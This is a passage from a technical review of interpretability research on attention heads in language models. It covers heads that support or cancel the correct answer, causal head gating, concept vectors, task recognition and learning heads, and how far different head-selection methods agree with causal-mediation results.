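Wang then set the outputs of a whole group to zero on 500 new prompts per setting. The effect of removing a group is the average change in the readout:

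δ = average of [R(without the group) − R(unmodified)]

| Setting | δ without writers | δ without cancellers | δ without either | Accuracy, unmodified | Accuracy without cancellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% | 61.4% |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% | 60.0% |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% | 65.4% |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% | 59.0% |
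| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% | 58.2% |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% | 59.8% |

The signs stayed the same on new prompts in every setting. In the first row, removing the writers alone cuts the odds of the right label by about a fifth, and removing the cancellers alone raises them by about a third. The two groups cancel almost exactly, so anyone who removed all 14 heads at once would wrongly conclude that they hardly affect the answer.

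Removing the cancellers also raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the models barely manage these tasks. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and if all rules and number pairs are equally likely, always giving the more common label would score about 61 per cent on the hierarchical task and 71 per cent on the modular one. Only the 1.4-billion-parameter model clearly beat that second baseline, on the hierarchical task with its cancellers removed.

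Some of the ablations seem to change which label the model prefers overall. Without its writers, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 41.6 per cent on the hierarchical task and 31.2 per cent on the modular one, close to the 39 and 29 per cent it would get by always giving the rarer label. When Wang replaced both groups' outputs with their averages, accuracy rose in all six settings, by 1.6 to 12.8 points, while the readout fell in all six. The model is unlikely to have improved by using the rule better, and part of the gain from removing cancellers could also come from a shift in label preference. Counting the model's A and B answers before and after removing them would show how much.

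The sign of an individual head's dₕ is safer to interpret, because a head that always favours the same label contributes equally to both prompts in a pair and so has a dₕ of about zero.

Gains from removing heads also appear beyond small Pythia models. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on heads that pull a model's answer towards whatever the context contains. Masking 2 to 4 per cent of the heads raised accuracy on questions with context by 1.5 to 7.9 points in five of six models, while random masks of the same size did not raise it. Without context, the same masks lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on average, so heads that reduce accuracy on one kind of prompt may improve it on another.

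### What the cancellers respond to

Writers place 34 to 52 per cent of their attention on the labels in the examples. Cancellers place 9 to 17 percentage points less there and more on the commas and spaces before the answer. A head's output also depends on the value vectors it attends to. For 20 of the 27 canceller assignments, most of the opposition comes from the examples and the query rather than from punctuation. In each setting, Wang took the canceller with the strongest negative contribution and shuffled which value vector went with which attention weight. This removed 52 to 83 per cent of its opposition.

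*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) offers an older explanation for heads that lower the right answer. It describes a head in GPT-2 Small that acts when earlier layers predict a word already in the text. After "All's fair in love and", those layers may predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour accounts for 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on ordinary text and improves the model's predictions overall. On a narrow task where the right answer is a word from the prompt, the same head lowers the right answer's score.

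Wang's cancellers don't seem to be responding mainly to the writers that Wang identified, although 23 of the 27 assignments have a writer in an earlier layer. If they were mainly suppressing those writers' predictions, removing the writers would leave less to suppress, and removing the cancellers should then have a smaller effect. In the table, removing the cancellers raises the readout by 0.11 to 0.25 nats when the writers are already removed, about as much as when the writers are in place (0.13 to 0.29). The cancellers may still be suppressing predictions from other heads.

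### The same heads on other tasks

Cancellers from one rule family still lower the right answer's score in the other, partly because half of the distinct cancellers appear in both lists. A harder test used the 410-million-parameter model on antonyms and country capitals, with four examples in each prompt. Removing either set of cancellers raised the right capital's score, by 0.14 for one set and 0.23 for the other. On antonyms, removing the six hierarchical cancellers lowered the right answer's score by 1.56, so as a group these heads raise the score of the right antonym.

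The three modular cancellers are all among those six, but removing just these three changed the antonym score by only 0.03, so the support must come mainly from the other three heads or from the way the six combine. The canceller that most strongly opposes the answer on both rule tasks helps a little with antonyms (0.07) and has almost no effect on capitals.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports a milder change. A head that works strongly against the right name in sentences about who gave something to whom has a similar but weaker effect in questions about the colours of objects. In both studies, a list of harmful heads from one task is a poor guide to which heads to remove for another.

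Ignoring the sign doesn't solve the problem either. Wang ranked all heads by the absolute change in the readout when their average replaced their output, and took the top 20:

| Task | Writers in the top 20 | Cancellers in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 1 of 27 | 9 of 14 |
| Modular | 16 of 27 | 1 of 13 |

The figures combine the three models. Random sets of 20 heads would contain about two of the hierarchical writers, so on that task the ranking finds writers no better than chance. The sign of a head reflects only its direct effect on the model's output, while replacing the head's output also changes what later layers do, which may partly explain this result.

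### Causal head gating

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) classify every head in a model rather than a preselected shortlist. At every token, they multiply each head's output by a gate G between 0 and 1. They fit the gates by gradient descent while keeping the model's parameters fixed. A gate of 1 leaves the output unchanged and a gate of 0 removes it. Unlike soft head selection, the method doesn't replace what it removes.

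A gate that ends near 1 is ambiguous, because the head may be useful or may simply make no difference. Nam and colleagues separate the two cases by fitting the gates twice with opposite pressures. The loss is

L(G) = −Σ log P(y | x, G) − λ Σⱼ σ⁻¹(Gⱼ)

where y is the right text for prompt x and σ⁻¹ converts a gate back to its logit, with a limit on its size. A positive λ pushes every gate gently towards 1 and gives the values G⁺. A negative λ pushes them towards 0 and gives G⁻. Both fits start from the same gates, which come from an earlier fit with λ = 0. Three scores follow, shown here for three invented heads:

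| G⁺ | G⁻ | Facilitating: G⁻ | Interfering: 1 − G⁺ | Irrelevant: G⁺(1 − G⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

If a head's gate stays open even when it is pushed to close, the task depends on that head. If the gate closes even when it is pushed to open, the head hurts performance on the task. If the gate moves whichever way it is pushed, the head probably has little effect.

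The researchers fitted gates on four Llama 3 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, for syntax, common-sense questions and mathematics. As a check, they started from the G⁺ gates and compared the model's predictions with each head fully open and fully closed. Closing facilitating heads made the right text less probable, closing interfering heads made it more probable, and closing irrelevant heads had almost no effect. This confirms that the scores describe the gated model, but it is weaker evidence about the ordinary model, in which all the other heads are fully open.

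On syntax, 63.0 per cent of heads scored at least 0.5 for irrelevance and 25.6 per cent did so for facilitation. The figures were similar for common-sense questions. On mathematics, the share of facilitating heads rose to 52.6 per cent, perhaps because the model had to write out several steps.

These proportions were very similar across the four models, but the heads in each class changed from run to run. The table shows how many heads in Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.5 in all ten runs, and how many did so in at least one.

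| Task | Facilitating in every run | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in every run | Interfering in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% | 0.0% | 59.2% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% | 0.6% | 22.2% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% | 1.0% | 21.2% |

The interfering label is especially unstable. On syntax, about 11 per cent of heads are interfering in a typical run, after subtracting the other two classes. If each run labelled a random 11 per cent of heads as interfering, about 70 per cent would get the label at least once in ten runs. The actual figure is 59.2 per cent, which is not far below that. A single fit is therefore of little use for finding heads that oppose the answer on syntax.

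Nam and colleagues think the runs differ because a model contains many overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, so a head's role depends on which others are active. This fits with several earlier searches having settled on different sets. The problem should affect Wang's signs less, because each one comes from changing a single head while the rest of the model runs normally.

A variant of the method isolates part of a task. It fits one set of gates to keep the model's performance on one version of a task and destroy it on another, by minimizing

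L(G; version to keep) − L(G; version to forget)

with λ negative. The two versions used either ten examples or an instruction with one example. Nam and colleagues fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth. When the gates were meant to destroy performance with ten examples, accuracy on the sixth task fell to zero on such prompts but usually stayed well above zero with instructions. The separation wasn't always clean. On plurals, gates that kept the instruction version still cut its accuracy from 98 to 21 per cent.

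### What each method can do about an opposing head

A head can oppose whichever answer is right, or it can push against the same answer on every prompt. Methods for building task representations affect these two kinds of head differently, depending on whether they subtract a head's mean output or replace its output with the mean. Suppose a positive number means support for label A. A head of the first kind contributes −0.2 when A is right and +0.2 when B is right. If both labels are equally common, its mean is 0, so subtracting the mean changes nothing, but replacing the output with the mean removes the opposition. A head of the second kind contributes −0.2 on every prompt, in a task where the answer is always A. Its mean is −0.2, so replacing its output with the mean changes nothing, but subtracting the mean brings its contribution to 0.

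| Operation | Head that opposes whichever label is right | Head that opposes in the same way every time |
|---|---|---|
| Add a sum of other heads' means | Opposition remains | Opposition remains |
| Add this head's mean with a weight of −1 | Opposition remains | Opposition disappears |
| Replace its output with the mean | Opposition disappears | Opposition remains |
| Interpolate halfway to the mean | Opposition halves | Opposition remains |
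| Close its gate | Opposition disappears | Opposition disappears |

Wang's cancellers seem closer to the first kind, since most of their opposition depends on the examples and the query. The negative weights that a learnable task vector allows would be of little direct use against such heads. They would be more useful against a head that favours English on every French translation prompt, for example.

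The table covers only a head's direct effect, and it applies only if the head behaves the same way on the prompts that supply the mean and those that receive it. A zero-shot prompt has no examples, so a head that misuses examples may do no harm there. Replacing its output with its mean from few-shot prompts could introduce that harm. This may also explain why patching the low-valued heads lowered accuracy in Park and colleagues' experiments.

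Replacement is the most directly tested of these operations. When Wang replaced the cancellers' outputs with their task means on few-shot prompts, the readout rose by 0.09 to 0.29 nats in all six settings, while accuracy changed by −0.2 to +7.4 points. Those means presumably average over all the rules in a family, so they wouldn't specify which rule to follow, whereas a task vector should.

Results from larger models also support removing some heads. Besides the gating results, *Heads up! Large Language Models Can Perform Tasks Without Your Instruction* (2025) reports that suppressing heads outside the group a task relies on can improve performance.

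In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) tested a negative coefficient on heads' current outputs rather than their mean outputs. They chose heads in Mistral 7B whose outputs line up with words on a given topic and reversed the sign of those outputs. Reversing 32 of the 1,024 heads cut the number of toxic responses to 66 per cent of its original level on one set of prompts and 49 per cent on another. Reversing random heads gave 113 and 95 per cent. This shows that a negative coefficient can reverse a head's influence, but Basile and colleagues selected the heads by topic, not for opposing a right answer.

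None of these experiments subtracts the mean output of a known canceller. Saglam and colleagues fit weights that can do so, but they didn't check whether the heads with negative weights oppose the answer. The experiments also don't add a function vector while switching the cancellers off, which would show how much of the vector's effect those heads cancel.

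## How far the chosen heads agree with the causal-mediation set

There is no list of correct heads to check these methods against. The closest thing to a common reference is the set of heads with the highest AIE, so one way to compare the methods is to count how many of those heads each one picks.

| Method | How it chooses heads | Heads used | Negative weights | Injection | Separate heads for each task | Overlap with AIE heads |
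|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todd and colleagues | Highest AIE | About 2% | No | Sum at one layer | No | Defines the set |
| Hojel and colleagues | REINFORCE search | Set by the search | No | Replacement | Both versions | Not reported |
| Huang and colleagues | REINFORCE search | Set by the search | No | Replacement | Yes | Not reported |
| Saglam and colleagues | Fitted weights | All | Yes | Sum at every layer | Yes | Not reported |
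| Park and colleagues | Fitted values from 0 to 1 | All, about half with high values | No | Interpolation | Yes | Not reported |
| Pham and colleagues | Relevance of attention to task words | 20 heads (2 to 3.5%) | No | At one layer or at each head | Both versions | Mostly different heads |
| Adler and colleagues | Longest remainder | 10 heads | No | At one layer or at each head | Yes | 2 or 3 of 10 on Gemma, 4 to 7 on GPT-J |
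| *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* | Direct effect on the answer | 11 to 15 heads | Heads have signs | None, only ablation | For each family of rules | Not reported |

The overlap with the causal-mediation set is unknown for all the methods that search for heads or fit values to them. The papers on the REINFORCE searches, the learnable task vector and SITE don't report it, and nobody else seems to have measured it. Counting the shared heads would take little extra work, since two groups already had both sets. Hojel and colleagues ran causal mediation on their image model as a baseline, and Park and colleagues computed function vectors for Llama 3.1 8B.

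### How much overlap to expect by chance

If one method chooses a heads and another chooses b heads, both at random from a model's N heads, each head in the first set has probability b/N of being in the second. The two sets therefore share ab/N heads on average.

SITE gives high values to about 512 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B. A random set of that size would contain five of the top ten AIE heads on average. The probability that it contains all ten is

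(512/1024) × (511/1023) × … × (503/1015) ≈ 1/1,070

and it would contain at least eight about once in 19 draws. Finding eight of the ten among SITE's high-valued heads would therefore be weak evidence of agreement. Smaller sets make a much more sensitive test. Two random sets of 20 from a model with 672 heads share 0.6 on average, and they share seven or more less than once in two million draws.

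Taking only the ten heads with the highest SITE values wouldn't help much, because hundreds of heads have values near 1 and the tiny differences among them mean little. The learnable task vector gives every head a weight, so it automatically includes the whole AIE set. In GPT-J, the ten heads with the largest weights would share an average of 0.2 heads with the AIE set by chance, but a large weight is not a reliable sign that a head matters.

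Two methods share more heads by chance if both tend to select from the same layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, two random sets of 20 heads share 0.4 heads on average when drawn from all 32 layers, and 1.25 when drawn from the same ten layers. An overlap somewhat above 0.4 may therefore show only that the two methods select heads from similar layers.

Agreement with the published heads also has a practical upper limit, because Adler and colleagues recovered only seven or eight of the ten when they reran causal mediation on GPT-J.

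### Different heads for instructions and examples

Causal mediation also picks different heads depending on whether the prompt presents a task through instructions or examples. Davidson and colleagues found that the top-20 sets for the two kinds of prompt shared only seven heads in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. Even four is well above chance, since random sets would share that many only about four times in 10,000.

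The counts were the same in the base models and in the versions trained to follow instructions, but that training changed where the instruction heads lie. In the base models, the heads found only with instructions were on average several layers deeper than those found with examples, while in the trained models the two groups were at almost the same depth.

To test whether the differences matter, the researchers took the heads from one ranking but used their mean outputs on the other kind of prompt. Accuracy fell in both directions, but usually fell less for instruction heads with means from examples. Heads unrelated to either ranking and heads with the lowest scores did not improve accuracy. The instruction heads therefore seem to play a minor part when the prompt contains examples, while the example heads seem less useful for instructions.

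Part of the disagreement could come from the corrupted prompts, because the shuffled examples still showed the answer format, while the text that replaced the instructions usually didn't. But the researchers tried three kinds of replacement text, including instructions for other tasks, and the top heads didn't differ much across them.

These results suggest that there is no single causal-mediation set. A method that fits its heads on instructions might closely match the AIE heads for instructions but still miss most of the heads Todd and colleagues would have picked.

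### Heads that represent a concept in any format

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, looked for heads that represent a task the same way whatever the prompt's format. They used seven tasks, such as antonyms and plurals, each in three formats: English word pairs, word pairs in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. They used 50 prompts for each combination of task and format, or 1,050 in total.

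Each head's score is based on the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts. The score is the rank correlation between these similarities and a target that is 1 if the two prompts show the same task and 0 otherwise.

Suppose four prompts cover two tasks, antonyms and plurals, each as word pairs and as multiple-choice questions. Of the six pairs of prompts, two share a task and two share a format. A head scores 1 if its outputs have a similarity of 0.9 for prompts that share a task and 0.1 for all other pairs. It scores −0.5 if the pairs with 0.9 similarity are instead those that share a format.

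The researchers call the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector. They computed AIE on the same data, across all the formats, and counted the heads that ranked near the top on both measures. The table shows these counts, with the number expected by chance in brackets.

| Model | Heads in the model | Shared in top 5 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0 (0.02) | 1 (0.4) | 12 (2.4) | 28 (9.8) |
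| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 (0.005) | 0 (0.1) | 1 (0.5) | 6 (2.0) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 0 (0.03) | 4 (0.5) | 15 (3.2) | 39 (12.8) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5,120 | 0 (0.005) | 1 (0.1) | 3 (0.5) | 13 (2.0) |

Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of head are largely distinct. This is true of the top-ranked heads, which are the ones that go into the vectors. But the lack of overlap in the top five rules out only strong agreement, because chance would also give zero overlap almost every time. Among the top 100, the rankings share three to seven times as many heads as chance predicts. Some of this overlap could arise because both kinds of head are common in similar layers. The two scores are probably related, even though they rank different heads highest.

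The researchers also checked whether AIE misses the concept heads because it normally patches between prompts of the same format. In Llama 3.1 70B, they patched mean outputs from one format into corrupted prompts of another. In all six format combinations, the top five heads included one to four of the usual AIE heads and none of the concept heads.

A task's function vector from word pairs is nearly perpendicular to its function vector from multiple-choice questions. Opiełka and colleagues infer that these heads contain no version of the task that a linear readout could find in every format. I don't think this follows. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular but have the same first coordinate. Function vectors could likewise share a task component and also have a large component that depends on the format. Patching in a single head's mean from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability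 of the right answer on English word pairs by as much as 0.23, which fits this explanation.

### Steering with concept vectors

To compare the two kinds of vector, the researchers wrote prompts with three examples of one task followed by two of English–French translation. The model normally continues with a translation, and the vector should switch it to the earlier task. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B with antonym vectors and the query "salty". Without a vector, the model gave "sweet" a probability of 2 per cent and the start of the French translation 49 per cent.

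| Prompts that supplied the vector | Largest rise with the function vector | Largest rise with the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet", 56 points | "sweet", 49 points |
| French word pairs | "su", the start of a French word, 31 points | "sweet", 54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, 53 points | "sweet", 35 points |

The function vector carried over the format of its source prompts, while the concept vector favoured the English antonym each time. Across tasks and models, function vectors were stronger when the formats matched, and concept vectors gave smaller but more consistent gains when they didn't. In another test, concept vectors from English antonym prompts made the model give Spanish antonyms when the examples in the prompt were Spanish.

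However, concept vectors had almost no effect with zero-shot prompts. They seem to strengthen a task that the prompt already contains, while function vectors can also introduce one. The researchers suggest that the concept heads may detect a task that other heads carry out, or be a backup the model doesn't normally need.

In the best settings, these vectors used five heads in the two largest models, three in Qwen2.5 7B and only one in Llama 3.1 8B, and were multiplied by 10 or 15. The results therefore compare only a few top-ranked heads of each kind, and they provide little evidence about the larger sets that SITE or a REINFORCE search would choose.

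### Recognising a task and learning it

A prompt with labelled film reviews shows the model both that the answer should be "positive" or "negative" and which reviews get which label. Earlier work called picking these up task recognition and task learning, respectively. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for separate heads that do each in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*.

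Every possible answer has a direction in the residual stream that raises its score at the output. Let u be the direction for the right label, u′ the direction for a wrong one, and a the head's output. P is the projection onto the space that all the label directions span. The two scores are

recognition = ‖Pa‖

learning = average of a · (u − u′) over the wrong labels, divided by ‖Pa‖

Suppose "positive" has the direction (1, 0, 0), "negative" has (0, 1, 0), and the right answer is "negative". A head with the output (3, 4, 12) has a recognition score of 5, because its projection, (3, 4, 0), has length 5, and a learning score of (4 − 3)/5 = 0.2. A head with the output (0, 2, 0) has a recognition score of 2 and a learning score of 1. The learning score doesn't depend on the size of the output, so a head with the output (0, 0.02, 0) also scores 1, although it would barely change the answer.

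The researchers took the top 3 per cent of heads by each score on seven classification tasks, and the two sets overlapped little. In Llama 3 8B, removing the recognition heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100 per cent to about 20 per cent. Removing the learning heads cut that share by only about 10 per cent but cut accuracy by about 30 per cent. Removing the learning heads did almost no harm when the researchers scrambled the letters of the example texts, which left nothing to learn from them.

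The recognition heads were much the same from task to task, whereas the learning heads varied. This also held when one prompt combined two tasks, naming a capital and giving an antonym. Removing the recognition heads for either task hurt performance on the other, while removing the learning heads for either task had little effect on the other.

Yang and colleagues then built task vectors from each set and added them halfway through the model on zero-shot prompts. On the classification tasks, vectors from recognition heads raised accuracy to about the level reached with examples in the prompt, while vectors from learning heads raised it much less. When the model instead had to write a film review with a given sentiment, another language model rated the reviews highest with vectors from learning heads. The same was true of book reviews with many possible sentiments. With Yi-34B, though, steering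 made the film reviews worse.

For the two Qwen models, however, vectors from learning heads did as well on classification as those from recognition heads. The researchers say the models' zero-shot accuracy of over 20 per cent suggests that they already recognise the tasks fairly well. But guessing among the valid labels would give about 40 per cent on average. A model that scores not far above 20 per cent may be giving many invalid answers, so better recognition could still have helped.

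The study doesn't compare either set with the AIE heads. It finds that recognition heads overlap heavily with induction heads, and it cites Yin and Steinhardt for a strong overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads. But in seven of Yin and Steinhardt's 12 models, the top induction heads and top function-vector heads had no heads in common. The two studies also define induction differently. Yang and colleagues measure how much a head attends to the labels in the examples, and the function-vector heads in GPT-J also attend to these labels.

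### Why the sets might differ

AIE and the fitted methods could choose different heads partly because they may give different weight to recognition as opposed to learning. Recognition adds little to a head's AIE, because shuffled examples still list the possible labels. It should count heavily in SITE and the mask search of Huang and colleagues, which can be fitted on prompts without examples.

Results on ANLI, which has three possible labels, fit this account. In the comparison by Park and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.0 per cent without examples and the same with a function vector. The REINFORCE mask reached 34.7 per cent, about chance, and SITE reached 47.3 per cent. The function vector apparently didn't make the model answer with a label, but its settings weren't tuned, so the choice of heads may not be the cause. Computing AIE on zero-shot prompts would be a better test. If the difference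 in prompts matters, the heads it selects should overlap more with SITE's.

Redundancy explains why different sets of heads can work equally well, but it doesn't fully explain why a search would choose different heads from those with the highest AIE. Two redundant heads can both have a high AIE, but only one has to be selected, so we would expect a search to omit some high-AIE heads, not to choose a completely different set. Redundancy among heads with low individual effects could produce a larger difference, because a search can combine many heads near the bottom of the AIE ranking.

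The form of injection matters for some comparisons, since a head whose output is already at its mean could get a large weight under additive injection but no useful gradient in SITE. But the form of injection can't explain the results of Davidson and colleagues or Opiełka and colleagues, who ranked their heads before building or injecting any vector.

Fitting effects are a particular problem for SITE, because even a fit to random vectors works well and could include about half of the AIE heads by chance. A useful control would fit SITE several times with real means and several times with random vectors, then count the AIE heads that each fit selects. Only a higher count with real means would show that the means lead SITE to select the same heads as causal mediation.

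The best-supported of these explanations is that the methods select for different things. Changing only how a prompt presents the task, or only the score, changes most of the top heads. It is unclear how much redundancy and fitting affect the overlap, because nobody has counted the AIE heads in the fitted sets.

### Necessity, decodability and transfer

Even complete agreement between two methods wouldn't settle what their heads do. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four kinds of evidence that researchers often treat as interchangeable:

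| Property | Test | A related test in work on task vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Removing the head damages the behaviour | Yin and Steinhardt's ablations |
| Decodability | The head's output reveals the task | Scores for concept heads |
| Repair | Restoring the head's own output in the same prompt undoes the damage | None of the main methods |
| Transfer | Moving the output to another prompt changes what the model does there | Zero-shot tests of function vectors |

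The average indirect effect (AIE) falls between repair and transfer. The mean activation it patches in comes from other prompts, as in transfer, but the corrupted prompt has the same kind of query and no clear competing task, as in repair.

Quirke tested heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on simple problems, such as adding and subtracting clock times. In Qwen2.5 7B, removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats on time problems and by at most 0.486 nats on other kinds of problem. Restoring the leading head's output while the model processed the prompt reversed 82 per cent of the effect of removing that head.

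This head's output evidently carried general information about the source prompt rather than the choice between adding and subtracting, although the head looks like it makes that choice. If it selected the calculation, moving its output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt should make the model add. The move raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209 nats, but the rise was 1.338 nats in a control where both prompts required the same calculation.

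None of the eight heads or sets of heads that passed the repair test in the main comparison passed the transfer test. In some cases the transferred output had no effect or shifted the answer in the wrong direction, and in others the controls shifted the answer just as much.

In the same kind of test, a function vector raised the success rate on a comparison task in Qwen from 26.7 to 80.0 per cent when the prompt did not specify the task. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, the same vector left the success rate at zero. Zero-shot accuracy is therefore evidence that a vector can supply a missing task, but not that it can override a stated one. The antonym vectors of Opiełka and colleagues did override a translation task, but the prompt in that experiment also contained three antonym examples.

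The negative results have limits too. Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type, and each type had 25 problems. Quirke also had no head known to carry a calculation that could override the prompt's own, so the test might have missed such a head. The closest control was a small transformer trained from scratch to add and subtract. In one of three training runs, it formed a compact signal for the operation, and moving it changed the answer 94 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the strongest random control. That signal was in the residual stream rather than in a single head.
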